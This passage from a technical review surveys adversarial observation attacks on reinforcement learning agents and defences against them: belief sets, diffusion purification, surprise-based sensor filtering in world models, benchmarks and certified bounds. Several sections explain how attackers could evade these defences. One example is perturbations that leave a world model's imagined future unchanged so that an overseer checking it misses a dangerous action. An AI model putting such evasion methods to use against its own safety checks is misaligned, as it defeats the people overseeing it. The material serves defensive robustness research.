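"Belief alone" is an ordinary DQN that acts on one predicted state. It scored higher than the −53 that the same DQN scored on raw observations, so the prediction helps even without the maximin rule. The further rise to 176 with the full method is harder to interpret, because that method changes the action rule, the number of candidate states and the training of the Q-network at once.

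Venkatesh and colleagues separated the effect of training from the effect of the decision rule by keeping each trained Q-function fixed and changing only how the agent acts. On the five-by-five grid, they scored each agent by its worst return across 21 attackers and the case with no attacker. Among agents trained with the pessimistic update, acting by the maximin rule over the belief set gave a better worst return than acting greedily on the observation in 90% of cases. For agents trained under attack with the ordinary update, the figure was 76%. Most of the protection comes from what the agent does at run time, so a defender cannot train with belief sets and then drop them to save computation. The computation per decision rose by a factor of about 2 on the continuous grid, 7 on the small grid and 34 on CartPole.

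In the same study, the maximin rule without history again did badly. On the continuous grid, against an attacker who searched for the most harmful observation, the agent using this rule, which considered every state within the attacker's budget of the latest observation, scored −26.0. An ordinary DQN scored −20.8, and an agent with a belief box scored 2.0.

### Purifying single Atari frames

An Atari frame has 84 × 84 pixels, which Sun and Zheng consider too many for their belief network. For Atari games they use another algorithm, diffusion-assisted pessimistic DQN (DP-DQN), which relies on a prior over valid states, meaning states the game can reach. In Pong, for example, a white bar always has a grey level of 236. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can change each of the bar's pixels to any level between 221 and 251, so the altered frame almost never matches a real one.

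Sun and Zheng trained a diffusion model on frames from 30 unattacked episodes. At run time, the model starts from the observed frame and removes noise for a few steps, as DMBP does. It produces four purified versions of the frame, and the agent applies the maximin rule to them.

DP-DQN does not use transitions, so it has no basis for rejecting a realistic frame from a different moment in the game. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reduced its Pong score to about −21 with realistic false frames.

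Purification works very well against ordinary pixel attacks. The standard version of DP-DQN scored between 19.3 and 19.9 on Pong under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD at every budget tested, including 15/255, where SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN collapse. Without an attack, it scored slightly below the ordinary DQN on Pong (19.9 compared with 21) and further below it on Freeway (28.8 compared with 34).

The ablation results in Pong, under the PA-AD attack at 15/255, differed from those in the maze. An ordinary DQN with purified frames scored 18.8 and the full method scored 19.3, a difference smaller than the spread between episodes. The maximin rule without the purifier scored −21. The purifier therefore provides almost all of the protection in Pong, and there is no clear evidence from this test that the maximin rule adds anything.

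The maze would be much harder for a purifier. Moving the agent's coordinates by half a unit usually gives another valid position, so a purifier can't detect the change using only a prior over valid states. Detecting it requires the agent's history. For this reason, Sun and Zheng expect DP-DQN to do worse than BP-DQN in the maze, though they did not test this.

They describe DP-DQN as independent of the attack budget, because a single policy trained at 1/255 handled all three budgets. However, the purifier used 10 denoising steps at the two smaller budgets and 30 at the largest. They found that extra steps do not reduce the score, so a defender who does not know the budget could always use 30. The extra steps take time, and the standard version processed only 6.6 frames per second, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. A faster diffusion model raised this to 93, but its results in Pong were less stable.

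### The theorem on performance loss

Sun and Zheng also prove a bound on how much value an agent loses by being pessimistic. Let Q* be the optimal action values without an attack, and Qₙ the values that the agent really obtains under attack with its policy after n rounds of training. In the long run, the largest gap between them is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=2\varepsilon\gamma\left(l_r+l_p\,|S|\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

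Here |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. The constants l_r and l_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities can change between nearby states. The factor 2ε arises because the agent may plan for a state two budgets away from the true one. On the line, a robot at 6 may observe 7 and prepare for being at 8.

The theorem shows that the loss shrinks to zero in proportion to the budget. It is almost useless as a numerical guarantee, for the same reason as Zhang and colleagues' bound. At γ = 0.99, the leading factor is 19,900, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is informative only if Δ is below about 0.005. Even if the transition term were zero, the bound would be informative only if the reward varied by no more than about 0.0025 within the budget.

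The transition term is far more restrictive because it grows with the number of states. With 100 states, no transition probability could change by more than about one in four million within the budget. In a maze with deterministic moves, the same action from two neighbouring cells leads to different cells, so some transition probabilities change from 0 to 1. In the continuous Gridworld used in the experiments, the number of states is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

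The bound also does not cover the parts of the method that worked best. It applies to an exact table of values and an agent that considers every state within the budget, so it does not tighten when the history narrows the belief set.

An optimal policy that faces no attack is also a harsh standard for the agent, since some loss under attack may be unavoidable. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) compute the best return that an agent with memory can guarantee from a known distribution of starting states. They tested their algorithm on 12 decisions of Freeway, with two possible starting screens that the attacker could make look alike. The value was 0.857 without an attacker, about 0.759 when both sides ignored the past, and 0.817 when both sides remembered it, so memory recovered more than half of the loss.

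Memory can hurt the agent, because the attacker can use it too. Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-step game in which the agent's value falls from 0.25 to 0 when both sides can remember the past. They also prove that, even with memory, some games have no single policy that is best from every starting state. Their exact method is practical only for short games, because every two additional steps multiply the computing time by 20 to 30.

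## Latent world models: surprise as a filter, and the model as a target

When Sun and Zheng moved from the maze to Atari, they stopped using the agent's history because their belief network could not handle so many pixels. A latent world model can keep the history because it compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state. It also learns how the latent state changes from step to step. An agent with such a model already predicts its next state, so a defender can check observations without training a separate dynamics model. But a false image that changes the latent state can leave an error in the agent's memory after the image has gone.

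### Memory, prior and posterior in DreamerV3

Danijar Hafner and colleagues built DreamerV3 to learn many kinds of task from images, including robot control and Atari games. Its core is a recurrent state-space model, which has a memory h and a latent state z:

$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(z_t\mid h_t),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$$

The deterministic function f updates the memory h from the previous memory, latent state and action. The prior p is a probability distribution over the current latent state z given h alone. The posterior q also uses the encoded observation x. The agent chooses its action from h and z.

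The training loss has three parts. The prediction loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual image, the reward and whether the episode continued. The other two parts measure how far the posterior diverges from the prior. The dynamics loss holds the posterior fixed and moves the prior towards it, which teaches the model to predict. The representation loss holds the prior fixed and moves the posterior towards it, which favours latent states that are easy to predict, and has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight. Neither of these two losses has any effect once the divergence is below 1 nat (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so some disagreement between posterior and prior is normal even on clean observations.

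DreamerV3 trains its policy in imagination. The model runs forward for 15 steps using only the prior, and the policy learns from the predicted rewards and from a critic, a network that estimates the value of each latent state. The trained agent needs only the memory, the posterior and the policy to act, so a defender can use the prior to check observations.

### Calculating surprise

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a belief. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the usual definition, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between prior and posterior beliefs about the parameters of a process. In a recurrent state-space model, the beliefs are about the current latent state:

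$$\text{surprise}=\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

DreamerV3's latent state consists of categorical variables, but the calculation is easier to follow with one Gaussian variable. If the prior has mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ, and the posterior has mean μ_q and standard deviation σ_q, then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q}+\frac{\sigma_q^2+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2}-\frac12$$

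Suppose the prior puts a cart at 1.05 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the next image moves the estimate to 1.25 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05. The surprise is

$$\ln 2+\frac{0.05^2+0.20^2}{2\times0.10^2}-0.5=0.69+2.13-0.50=2.32\ \text{nats}$$

Most of this surprise comes from the gap between the means, which the formula squares and divides by the prior's variance, much as the chi-squared alarm does with the innovation. If the image had shown the cart exactly at the prior's mean, the surprise would still be 0.32, because the image made the estimate more precise. An image that gives no information leaves the posterior equal to the prior, so its surprise is zero. Low surprise can therefore mean that a sensor is accurate or that it is uninformative. A firm prior also keeps surprise low. *Mutual Information Surprise* points out that a single remarkable observation would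 barely shift physicists' established beliefs about particle lifetimes.

### WISER with several sensors

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., 2026) presents WISER, a method that uses surprise to choose which sensors an agent should ignore. WISER looks for the subset of sensors that gives the least surprise, and the agent acts on the latent state computed from that subset.

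A car with seven sensors has 127 possible subsets, and checking them all at every step would be slow. WISER uses a shortcut:

1. It computes the surprise for each sensor alone, with all the others blanked out.
2. It ranks the sensors by surprise.
3. It starts again from the full set and blanks out the most surprising sensor, then the next one as well, and so on, computing the surprise each time.
4. It keeps the latent state with the lowest surprise.

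With seven sensors, this takes 14 evaluations of the model. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of sensors n, and the ranking takes time proportional to n log n. According to the supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, the shortcut usually scored about as well as a search through every subset.

A blank sensor would raise the surprise of a model trained only with all its sensors working, so Zollicoffer and colleagues train the model with random sensors missing. At each time step, they blank out a random number of its n sensors, from 0 to n − 1, so at least one always remains. On six tasks, this slowed early training, but the final scores were about as high as with ordinary training or slightly higher.

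The experiments applied WISER to DreamerV3 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car had a lidar, a front camera, a collision sensor and four bird's-eye maps with different contents, and it had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. Up to five sensors failed at once, through Gaussian noise, glare, delay or jitter (random changes in brightness and contrast). As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to near zero or below, while WISER lost much less. Under Gaussian noise, WISER matched an agent trained on images with that noise, although WISER had not trained on it. Another agent, trained with missing sensors but given no rule for choosing which ones to ignore, remained sensitive to glare and delay, so training with missing sensors is probably not enough on its own.

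Delay reduced every agent's score, including WISER's. If little has changed on the road, a late frame probably has low surprise, because it is a real frame and close to the prior's prediction.

In Safety Gymnasium, simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons without hitting hazards. The agents had three overlapping camera views, and the faults were Gaussian noise, jitter, glare and occlusion (hiding parts of the image). WISER generally had the highest scores under these faults, and its ratio of score to safety violations was competitive with the other methods'.

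These tests all use noise and sensor faults, with at least one sensor always working, and none includes an attacker who tries to keep the surprise low. Such an attacker could exploit WISER's selection rule, which keeps the readings that surprise the model least. Suppose an uncompromised camera shows a pedestrian stepping into the road, while a falsified one shows the empty road that the prior predicts. The uncompromised camera causes more surprise, so WISER may blank it out. The designer can require WISER to keep certain sensors, but this helps only if the attacker cannot tamper with them. Illusory attacks and SHIFT, whose false observations agree with the dynamics, come close to this strategy.

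### WISER with one sensor

If the only sensor fails, the agent can still act on the model's prediction. WISER determines when to do this by testing how well the model reconstructs the image. The test resets the model's memory to its initial value, encodes and decodes the image, and measures the average pixel error. WISER accepts the image if the error is within five standard deviations of the normal average. Otherwise, it tests a denoised version, which the model reconstructs using its memory. If that version also fails, WISER rejects the image and the agent acts on the latent state that the prior predicts.

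This test checks whether an image looks normal, but not whether it follows from the previous one. A clean frame from another moment of the drive would pass, as it would with the purifier in DP-DQN. The dynamics only help to denoise or replace the image.

While WISER is rejecting images, the memory runs on its own predictions and can drift from the truth. When an image passes, WISER realigns the memory with it, which corrects the drift after an ordinary fault. But if a false image passed the test, WISER would presumably realign the memory with that too.

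On the four-lane road, under every type of noise, WISER scored higher than the ordinary agent, a median filter and HRSSM (a world model trained to suppress irrelevant detail). Raising the share of corrupted frames did more harm than making the noise stronger. Drift may explain this, because the agent has fewer good frames for correcting its memory.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other tests for rejecting images. One was Bayesian surprise. The other was an image classifier trained on 200,000 images to recognise Gaussian noise. With noise in 75% of the frames, the average scores on the four-lane road were:

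| Rejection test | Gaussian noise | Colour fringing | Jitter | Glare | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Bayesian surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |

The classifier was much better on the noise it had trained on, and it also handled occlusion well. It failed on the other three, where the surprise filter kept the average score above zero. Scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 131 to 634.

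A predicted latent state can also make an emergency manoeuvre more reliable. Zollicoffer and colleagues put the car in an unfamiliar situation and ordered a cautious response, such as pulling over. The response failed in 63% of cases when the agent kept using the unfamiliar observations, and in 8% when it used WISER.

They then applied the rejection idea to Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video diffusion model. They corrupted 75% of the input frames in a video of a robot pouring a drink and scored the video that the model generated from them. Rejecting bad frames raised the average quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The gain was largest for jitter (0.719 to 0.812) and smallest for occlusion (0.787 to 0.810). This shows that the idea works with a very different kind of model, but no agent acted on the video, so the experiment did not measure return under attack.

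### How an error stays in memory

If an attacker alters one image, the posterior gives a false latent state, which the function f writes into the memory. At the next step, the prior uses this memory and also predicts a wrong state. The next unaltered image usually corrects only part of the error, because the posterior depends on the memory as well as the image.

In simplified form, the errors combine as they do in a linear plant. Let e be the error in memory, b the error that each false image adds and A the share of the old error that survives a step:

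$$e_t=A\,e_{t-1}+b_t$$

If A is 0.5, an error of 1 from a single false image shrinks to about 0.06 after four clean ones. If every image adds an error of 1 in the same direction, the total approaches 2. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, they partly cancel, and the total settles at a magnitude of about 0.67. A memory therefore weakens brief or erratic attacks but strengthens steady ones. In a neural network, A is a matrix that changes with the state, so the same agent can recover faster in some situations than in others.

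*Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes later frames into account and uses the agent's memory to amplify the effect of a single-frame perturbation on future decisions.

A false latent state also distorts imagined futures, because the model starts each imagined sequence from its current memory and latent state and receives no new images to correct it. If a robot's latent state puts its gripper five centimetres too far left, every plan it considers starts from the wrong place. This matters for agents that plan while they act. But according to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy that learned from imagined experience may no longer consult the model once deployed. DreamerV3 has such a policy, so an attack on it works through the current memory and latent state, unless a filter such as WISER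 also makes it act on predictions.

### Four Dreamer agents under attack

In the ARB4WM benchmark, Zhang and colleagues attacked Dreamer and three variants, which differ mainly in how they learn to represent images. They used ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking and balancing. The attacker had full access to the networks and computed each perturbation with either FGSM or ten steps of PGD.

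Three of the benchmark's five attacks would also work against an agent without a world model. One changes the distribution over actions, one makes the actions more random, and one lowers the critic's value estimate. The other two attacks exploit the world model. One moves the latent state and memory away from their clean values, and the other increases the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is the surprise that WISER measures.

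The table gives results for two of the agents. Each score is an average over tasks and attack budgets, and 1 means a perfect score at every budget.

| Agent and tasks | Random noise | Different actions | More random actions | Lower value | Shifted latent state | Higher surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
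| R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Without an attack, both agents succeeded on at least 98% of MetaWorld episodes and scored above 0.90 on the Control Suite. R2-Dreamer was the most robust of the four on average, but the five attacks reduced its mean score to 0.56 and 0.38.

Lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. A Dreamer policy doesn't use the critic when it acts, so this attack must work through the latent state that the critic and policy share. Increasing the surprise did the most damage in only 4 of the 80, so an attacker has little reason to cause surprise deliberately. ARB4WM does not report how much surprise the more damaging attacks caused, so its results don't show whether WISER would have rejected their images.

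Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing on four Control Suite tasks, with budgets up to 0.12 (about 31 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1). R2-Dreamer's average scores under the five attacks were:

| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 0.71 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.78 |
| Every second frame | 0.74 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.93 |
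| Every sixth frame | 0.95 |

Three clean frames between attacks prevented most of the harm, so a single error does not usually stay in memory for long. Early attacks did more damage, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to errors that persist in memory. But an early attack also leaves the robot in a worse physical state, and the test does not separate the two effects. A walker that falls in the first half has to get up again even if its memory is perfect.

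An attacker may not need access to the victim's network. On one reaching task, perturbations computed for Dreamer-InfoNCE also reduced the other three agents' average scores to about 0.24 on the same scale.

The benchmark tested three simple defences that alter the image before the agent receives it and don't use the world model's predictions. JPEG compression and a median filter recovered part of the lost return against a static attacker, but less against an adaptive one. Adding Gaussian noise helped little and sometimes made things worse. The defences were most useful on a task where the arm slides a plate and least useful for balancing a pole, probably because they blur the thin pole that the agent has to track.

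### Stronger searches and steadier perturbations

The measured robustness of DreamerV3 depends heavily on how well the attacker chooses the attack. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, automated that choice. Their program searches over existing attack methods and their settings, starting with those that worked on similar tasks and adjusting them after each trial. They measured the damage as a normalised drop in reward:

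| Agent | Tasks | Random search | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 1.034 |
| DreamerV3 | 20 Control Suite tasks | 0.352 | 0.682 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 Atari games | – | 0.539 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 Control Suite tasks | – | 0.397 |
| TD-MPC2 | 10 Control Suite tasks | – | 0.621 |
| IRIS | 10 Atari games | – | 0.550 |

TD-MPC2 plans with its latent model while it acts, and IRIS replaces the recurrent memory with a transformer. Both lost a large part of their reward, so the weakness is not limited to the Dreamer design. Differences in loss between agents are less informative, because the agents were tested on different numbers of tasks.

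The figure of 1.034 is uncertain because another test of the full method on DreamerV3 in Atari gives 0.665, which is still well above random search. The program could also choose the attack budget, so some of its advantage may come from larger perturbations. Guo and colleagues did not test a defence.

On the Control Suite, random search changed the agent's action 72% of the time and WMAttack 80%, but WMAttack caused almost twice the loss, so many changes of action evidently do little harm.

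Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They found that DreamerV3's memory dilutes perturbations that vary sharply from frame to frame. Their attack instead lowers the critic's value estimate with perturbations that change slowly. The budget was 24/255, and each average comes from five episodes:

| Attack | Walker | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | 21 |
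| MAD | 935 | 7 |
| Universal perturbation | 731 | 18 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 17 |
| Illusory attack | 795 | 16 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 |

A separate PGD attack on each frame, also aimed at the critic, reduced the walker's score only to 832. PA-AD changed the action distribution more than CIVA did but reduced reward less. These results fit the simple memory equation, in which steady errors add up and erratic ones partly cancel.

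CIVA reduced the walker's reward by 26%. The Pong score fell by 86%, to 3, but the agent still won. Wang and colleagues gave each attack little computation per frame, so these figures are not an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do. They did not test any defences.

### Imagined futures as a safety check

Some robots use a world-action model, which predicts the robot's next actions together with the images that should result. An overseer could look at the predicted images and stop the robot if they show something dangerous. *SteerTrace* (2026) tests whether this check still works under attack.

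An ordinary attack changed the actions and the imagined future together. In 93% of the tested states, the imagined future was closer to the result of the attacked action than to the result of the clean action, so the overseer had some chance of noticing. When the attack was also designed to preserve the imagined future, that future was closer to the clean result in 93% of states and showed only 14% of the real change. The robot's hand still ended up 13.3 centimetres away from its clean position on average. On LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, this version of the attack left two of the models with success rates of 0 to 1%.

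*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) reports that an attack can also do the reverse, badly corrupting the imagined future while leaving the robot's success rate almost unchanged. The corruption matters when another system relies on the imagined future to judge whether an action is safe.

### Whether a world model makes an agent more robust

The best evidence that it does comes from comparing results on Pong. Tekgul and colleagues' universal perturbations reduced undefended DQN agents' scores to −19.8 or lower at a budget of 0.01. DreamerV3 still scored 18 under a universal perturbation with more than nine times that budget. However, the two studies used different image formats and training methods, and the attacks on DreamerV3 did not begin until step 200 of a 1,000-step episode. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

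Other results make DreamerV3 and related agents look fragile. Under WMAttack, DreamerV3 lost at least two-thirds of its normalised reward on Atari. In ARB4WM, even the most robust agent fell far below its normal score. ARB4WM, WMAttack and CIVA do not include an agent without a world model, so they cannot show whether the world model caused the weakness. One way to test this would be to train two agents with the same image encoder on the same tasks, one with a recurrent world model and one without, and attack both at the same budgets.

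Current evidence suggests that the memory gives some protection against brief or erratic attacks, but that a world model alone does not make an agent robust to an attacker who alters every frame and knows the network. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that these models can help block dangerous actions but also create new points of attack when a system relies on their predictions. WISER uses the model more fully than an ordinary Dreamer agent does, because it compares observations with the prior or replaces them with the model's predictions. Its protection against a deliberate attacker is unknown, because ARB4WM, WMAttack and CIVA did not test WISER, and Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test an optimised attack.

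## Certifying an episode with a learned model: CAROL

The results for world models come from tests against particular attacks, and a stronger attack can overturn them, as WMAttack did for DreamerV3. A learned dynamics model can also support a proof. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri use one to compute a lower bound on the total reward an agent earns over many steps, whatever observations an attacker within the budget shows it. Their method, CAROL, trains a policy and a model together, then follows ranges of states through both.

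### Carrying a box through the loop

Abstract interpretation is a technique for proving facts about programs. It runs a program on a set of inputs at once and computes a set that must contain every output the program could produce from them. This set may also contain outputs that can never occur, which simplifies the calculation but makes the result more conservative than necessary.

CAROL's sets are boxes, with one interval for each variable. A box has a centre c and a half-width d for each variable, so it covers everything from c − d to c + d. When a layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix M, the box changes as follows:

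$$(c,\;d)\ \to\ (Mc,\;|M|\,d)$$

Here |M| is M with its minus signs removed, so uncertainties in different inputs add up and never cancel. Most networks also contain ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. Applying a ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the output interval, so [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3]. Working through a network layer by layer in this way is called interval bound propagation (IBP). It needs only one pass through the network, but *SafeAdapt* (2026) notes that the bounds get looser as networks get deeper.

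The dynamics model is a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward. It comes from model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an existing reinforcement learning method on which CAROL builds. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded steps. For one coordinate with predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, this means minimising

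$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

To bound the reward, CAROL proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from a single state, which is a box of zero width.
2. It widens the box by the attack budget ε, to cover every observation the attacker could show.
3. It pushes the widened box through the policy, which gives a box of possible actions.
4. It pushes the action box and the original state box through the model, which gives boxes for the next state and the reward. Only the policy receives the widened box, because the attack does not move the robot.
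5. It widens both results by ε_E, a bound on the model's error.
6. It adds the reward interval to a running total and repeats from step 2 with the new state box. The lower end of the final total is the bound for this run.

CAROL takes the worst case over attacks but the average over random noise. It draws the noise for a run, keeps it fixed while it propagates the boxes, and averages the lower bounds from many runs. Yang and colleagues call this average the worst-case accumulative reward, or WCAR.

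The boxes include every observation within the budget at every step, so the bound holds however the attacker chooses among them. It covers attackers who adapt, attackers whose false observations follow the dynamics, and even an attacker who could foresee the noise. But CAROL computes the boxes before the agent runs, so unlike a belief set, they can't be narrowed using the agent's observations.

### A two-step example

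Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an environment whose state s is a single number that starts at 1. The next state is s + a + e, where a is the action and e is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The reward is s + a. The attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, and the policy uses the observed number as its action, so a = s when nobody attacks. The defender knows these equations exactly, so there is no model error.

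| Step | True state | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [0.5, 1.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Second | [1.5, 2.5] + e | [1, 3] + e | [1, 3] + e | [2.5, 5.5] + 2e |

The total is between 4 + 2e and 8 + 2e. Since e averages zero, the expected return is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 when there is no attack. An attacker who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the expected return to 4, so the lower bound cannot be improved in this case.

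If the defender had to learn the model, and each prediction of the next state or reward could be wrong by 0.1, the lower bound would fall by 0.4, to 3.6. Errors in the two predicted rewards account for 0.2 of the drop. The error in the second state accounts for the other 0.2, because it affects the second reward directly and again through the action.

### When intervals are too cautious

Now suppose the policy instead chooses a = −s. If the attacker shifts the observation by δ, the action is −(s + δ), and the reward is s − (s + δ) = −δ. The attacker can therefore lower the reward by at most 0.5 per step, and the true worst-case total reward over two steps is −1.

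Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2. The first reward is between −0.5 and 0.5, which is correct. Leaving out the noise, which cancels, the second state is also between −0.5 and 0.5, and the observation and action are both between −1 and 1. Adding the state and action intervals gives a second reward between −1.5 and 1.5. Because interval arithmetic does not track how the action depends on the state, the lower end combines a state of −0.5 with an action of −1, although the policy can only choose an action between 0 and 1 in that state.

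The gap grows quickly. If the state interval has half-width h, the next one has half-width 2h + 0.5, while the true half-width stays at 0.5. After ten steps, the interval bound on the total reward is −1,018, and the true worst case is −5. The bound is this loose even though a = −s is a good controller that returns the state to near zero at every step. Such controllers work by cancelling deviations, and plain intervals can't represent that cancellation.

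One remedy is to split the boxes. If the defender cuts the first range of observations into n equal parts and bounds each separately, the two-step bound becomes −1 − 1/n, or −1.1 with ten parts. With many variables, this soon takes too much computation. Hopper has 11 observed values, so halving the range of each gives 2,048 boxes at the first step alone.

Another is to use zonotopes, sets that record which uncertainties the variables share. Let the attacker's shifts be 0.5z₀ and 0.5z₁, where z₀ and z₁ are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. The second state is then −0.5z₀ and the second action is 0.5z₀ − 0.5z₁. Their sum is −0.5z₁, because the shared term cancels, and the total over both steps is at least −1, the correct answer. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains policies with zonotopes. Yang and colleagues kept to boxes because tighter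 sets take a lot of computation in training and may not give usable gradients.

They do use a tighter method, CROWN, to evaluate the finished policy. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so the output bounds are linear functions of the input, and some terms can cancel. Suppose a network computes s − max(0, 2s − 2) for s between 0.5 and 1.5. IBP bounds the two terms separately, by [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], which gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the output. CROWN replaces the second term with the line s − 0.5, which is at least as large throughout this range. The output is then at least s − (s − 0.5) = 0.5, the true minimum.

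CROWN takes more computation than IBP, and training requires a bound at every update. CROWN also helps only within the part of the loop that it bounds as one piece. If a verifier bounds the policy first and passes only a box of actions to the model, it again loses the link between state and action.

### Training a policy that can be certified

CAROL looks for the policy with the highest ordinary reward among those whose reward no attacker can reduce by more than a chosen amount Δ. Each training round fits the model to steps recorded in the real environment, runs the policy inside the model to generate more data, and then updates the policy. The update uses MBPO's normal loss together with a robustness loss:

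$$L_{\text{robust}}=R_o-R_{\min},\qquad \min_{\pi}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L_{\text{normal}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{robust}}-\Delta)$$

R_o is the reward in the model without an attack, and R_min is the lower bound from the boxes. The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the robustness loss exceeds Δ and falls, though never below zero, when the loss is smaller. The rules for boxes are differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can adjust the policy to keep its boxes narrow.

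A loose bound can penalise a policy that is already robust enough. In the two-step example with Δ = 1.5, the policy a = −s meets the requirement because an attacker can take away only 1. But the interval calculation gives a loss of 2, so training would keep raising λ and pushing the policy to change.

Yang and colleagues computed the robustness loss over a single step in all their experiments. The loss therefore measures how far a false observation can lower the next reward, but not how much it can lower later rewards by putting the robot in a worse state. SA-PPO and RADIAL also work one step at a time during training, but unlike them, CAROL passes the possible actions through the dynamics model to find their effect on reward. CAROL computes the bound over many steps only after training.

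As in other training with IBP, the attack budget starts near zero and grows gradually to its full size. Each training step takes about twice as long as in MBPO, because every box needs both a centre and a width. But generating the data for the normal loss inside the model saves many real steps. Yang and colleagues compared CAROL with a version that takes these data from the real environment. On Ant, they trained that version for 5 million steps and CAROL for 900,000. Across the four robots, CAROL learned much faster and ended with a comparable or better reward.

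### The soundness theorem

A certificate based on a learned model is only as good as the model. Let R be the expected reward under the strongest attacker, R̂ the WCAR computed from N runs, and T the number of steps. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R\ \ge\ \hat R-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[R^{\#}]}{N}}-\big(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C$$

R^# is the lower bound from one run. The first subtraction accounts for the limited number of runs. With 25 runs and 95% confidence, it equals 0.89 times the standard deviation of R^# across runs.

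The second subtraction is a penalty for the chance that the model is worse than assumed. At each step, the model's error may exceed ε_E with probability δ_E. If δ_E is 0.1, the chance of staying within the bound for all T steps is 0.9^T. The multiplier in front of C is the chance of exceeding the bound at least once, which is 0.65 over 10 steps and 0.88 over 20. To keep it at 0.1 over 20 steps, δ_E would have to be about 0.005.

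The constant C limits how far the reward can fall below the bound when the model does exceed ε_E:

$$C=L_r(1+L_\pi)\,d_E\ \frac{x^T+(1-x)T-1}{(1-x)^2},\qquad x=L_E L_\pi$$

Here d_E is the largest error the model can make. L_r, L_π and L_E are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the outputs of the reward function, the policy and the model can change with their inputs. Between 10 and 20 steps, the fraction grows from 16 to 36 if x is 0.5, and from 1,013 to more than a million if x is 2. Yang and colleagues do not give a value of C for any of their robots.

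The printed constant also looks too small. The factor x counts only the effect of a state error on the next state through the action, but the error can also carry over directly. In the two-step example, a policy that always took the same action would have L_π = 0, so the formula would give zero error at the next step. Since the next state is s + a, however, the whole error would remain. Replacing L_E L_π with L_E(1 + L_π) would cover both effects and make C larger.

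The theorem makes two assumptions that matter in practice. The first is that the environment's noise is Gaussian and does not depend on the state or action. A road with a single icy patch would break this assumption, because a car's movement is less predictable on the ice. The simulated robots in the experiments satisfy it trivially because their physics has no randomness.

The other assumption is that the error bound holds, with probability 1 − δ_E, for any state and action. Nobody can check them all, so Yang and colleagues measured the errors along the paths of a set of random policies and used the level that held with probability 0.9. A robot that takes random actions rarely runs properly, so these measurements may be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for a trained policy. An attacker could also steer the robot towards states where the model is poor. Either problem could raise the bound's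 true failure rate above 10% per step.

### Certified rewards by horizon

Yang and colleagues computed the certificates for four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), with an attack budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, on each observed value. They plot WCAR divided by the number of steps, averaged over 25 starting states. The plotted values include the widening by ε_E but leave out the sampling term and the model penalty, which the theorem subtracts. The plots therefore show the first term of the theorem's bound, and the guaranteed reward is lower by an unknown amount.

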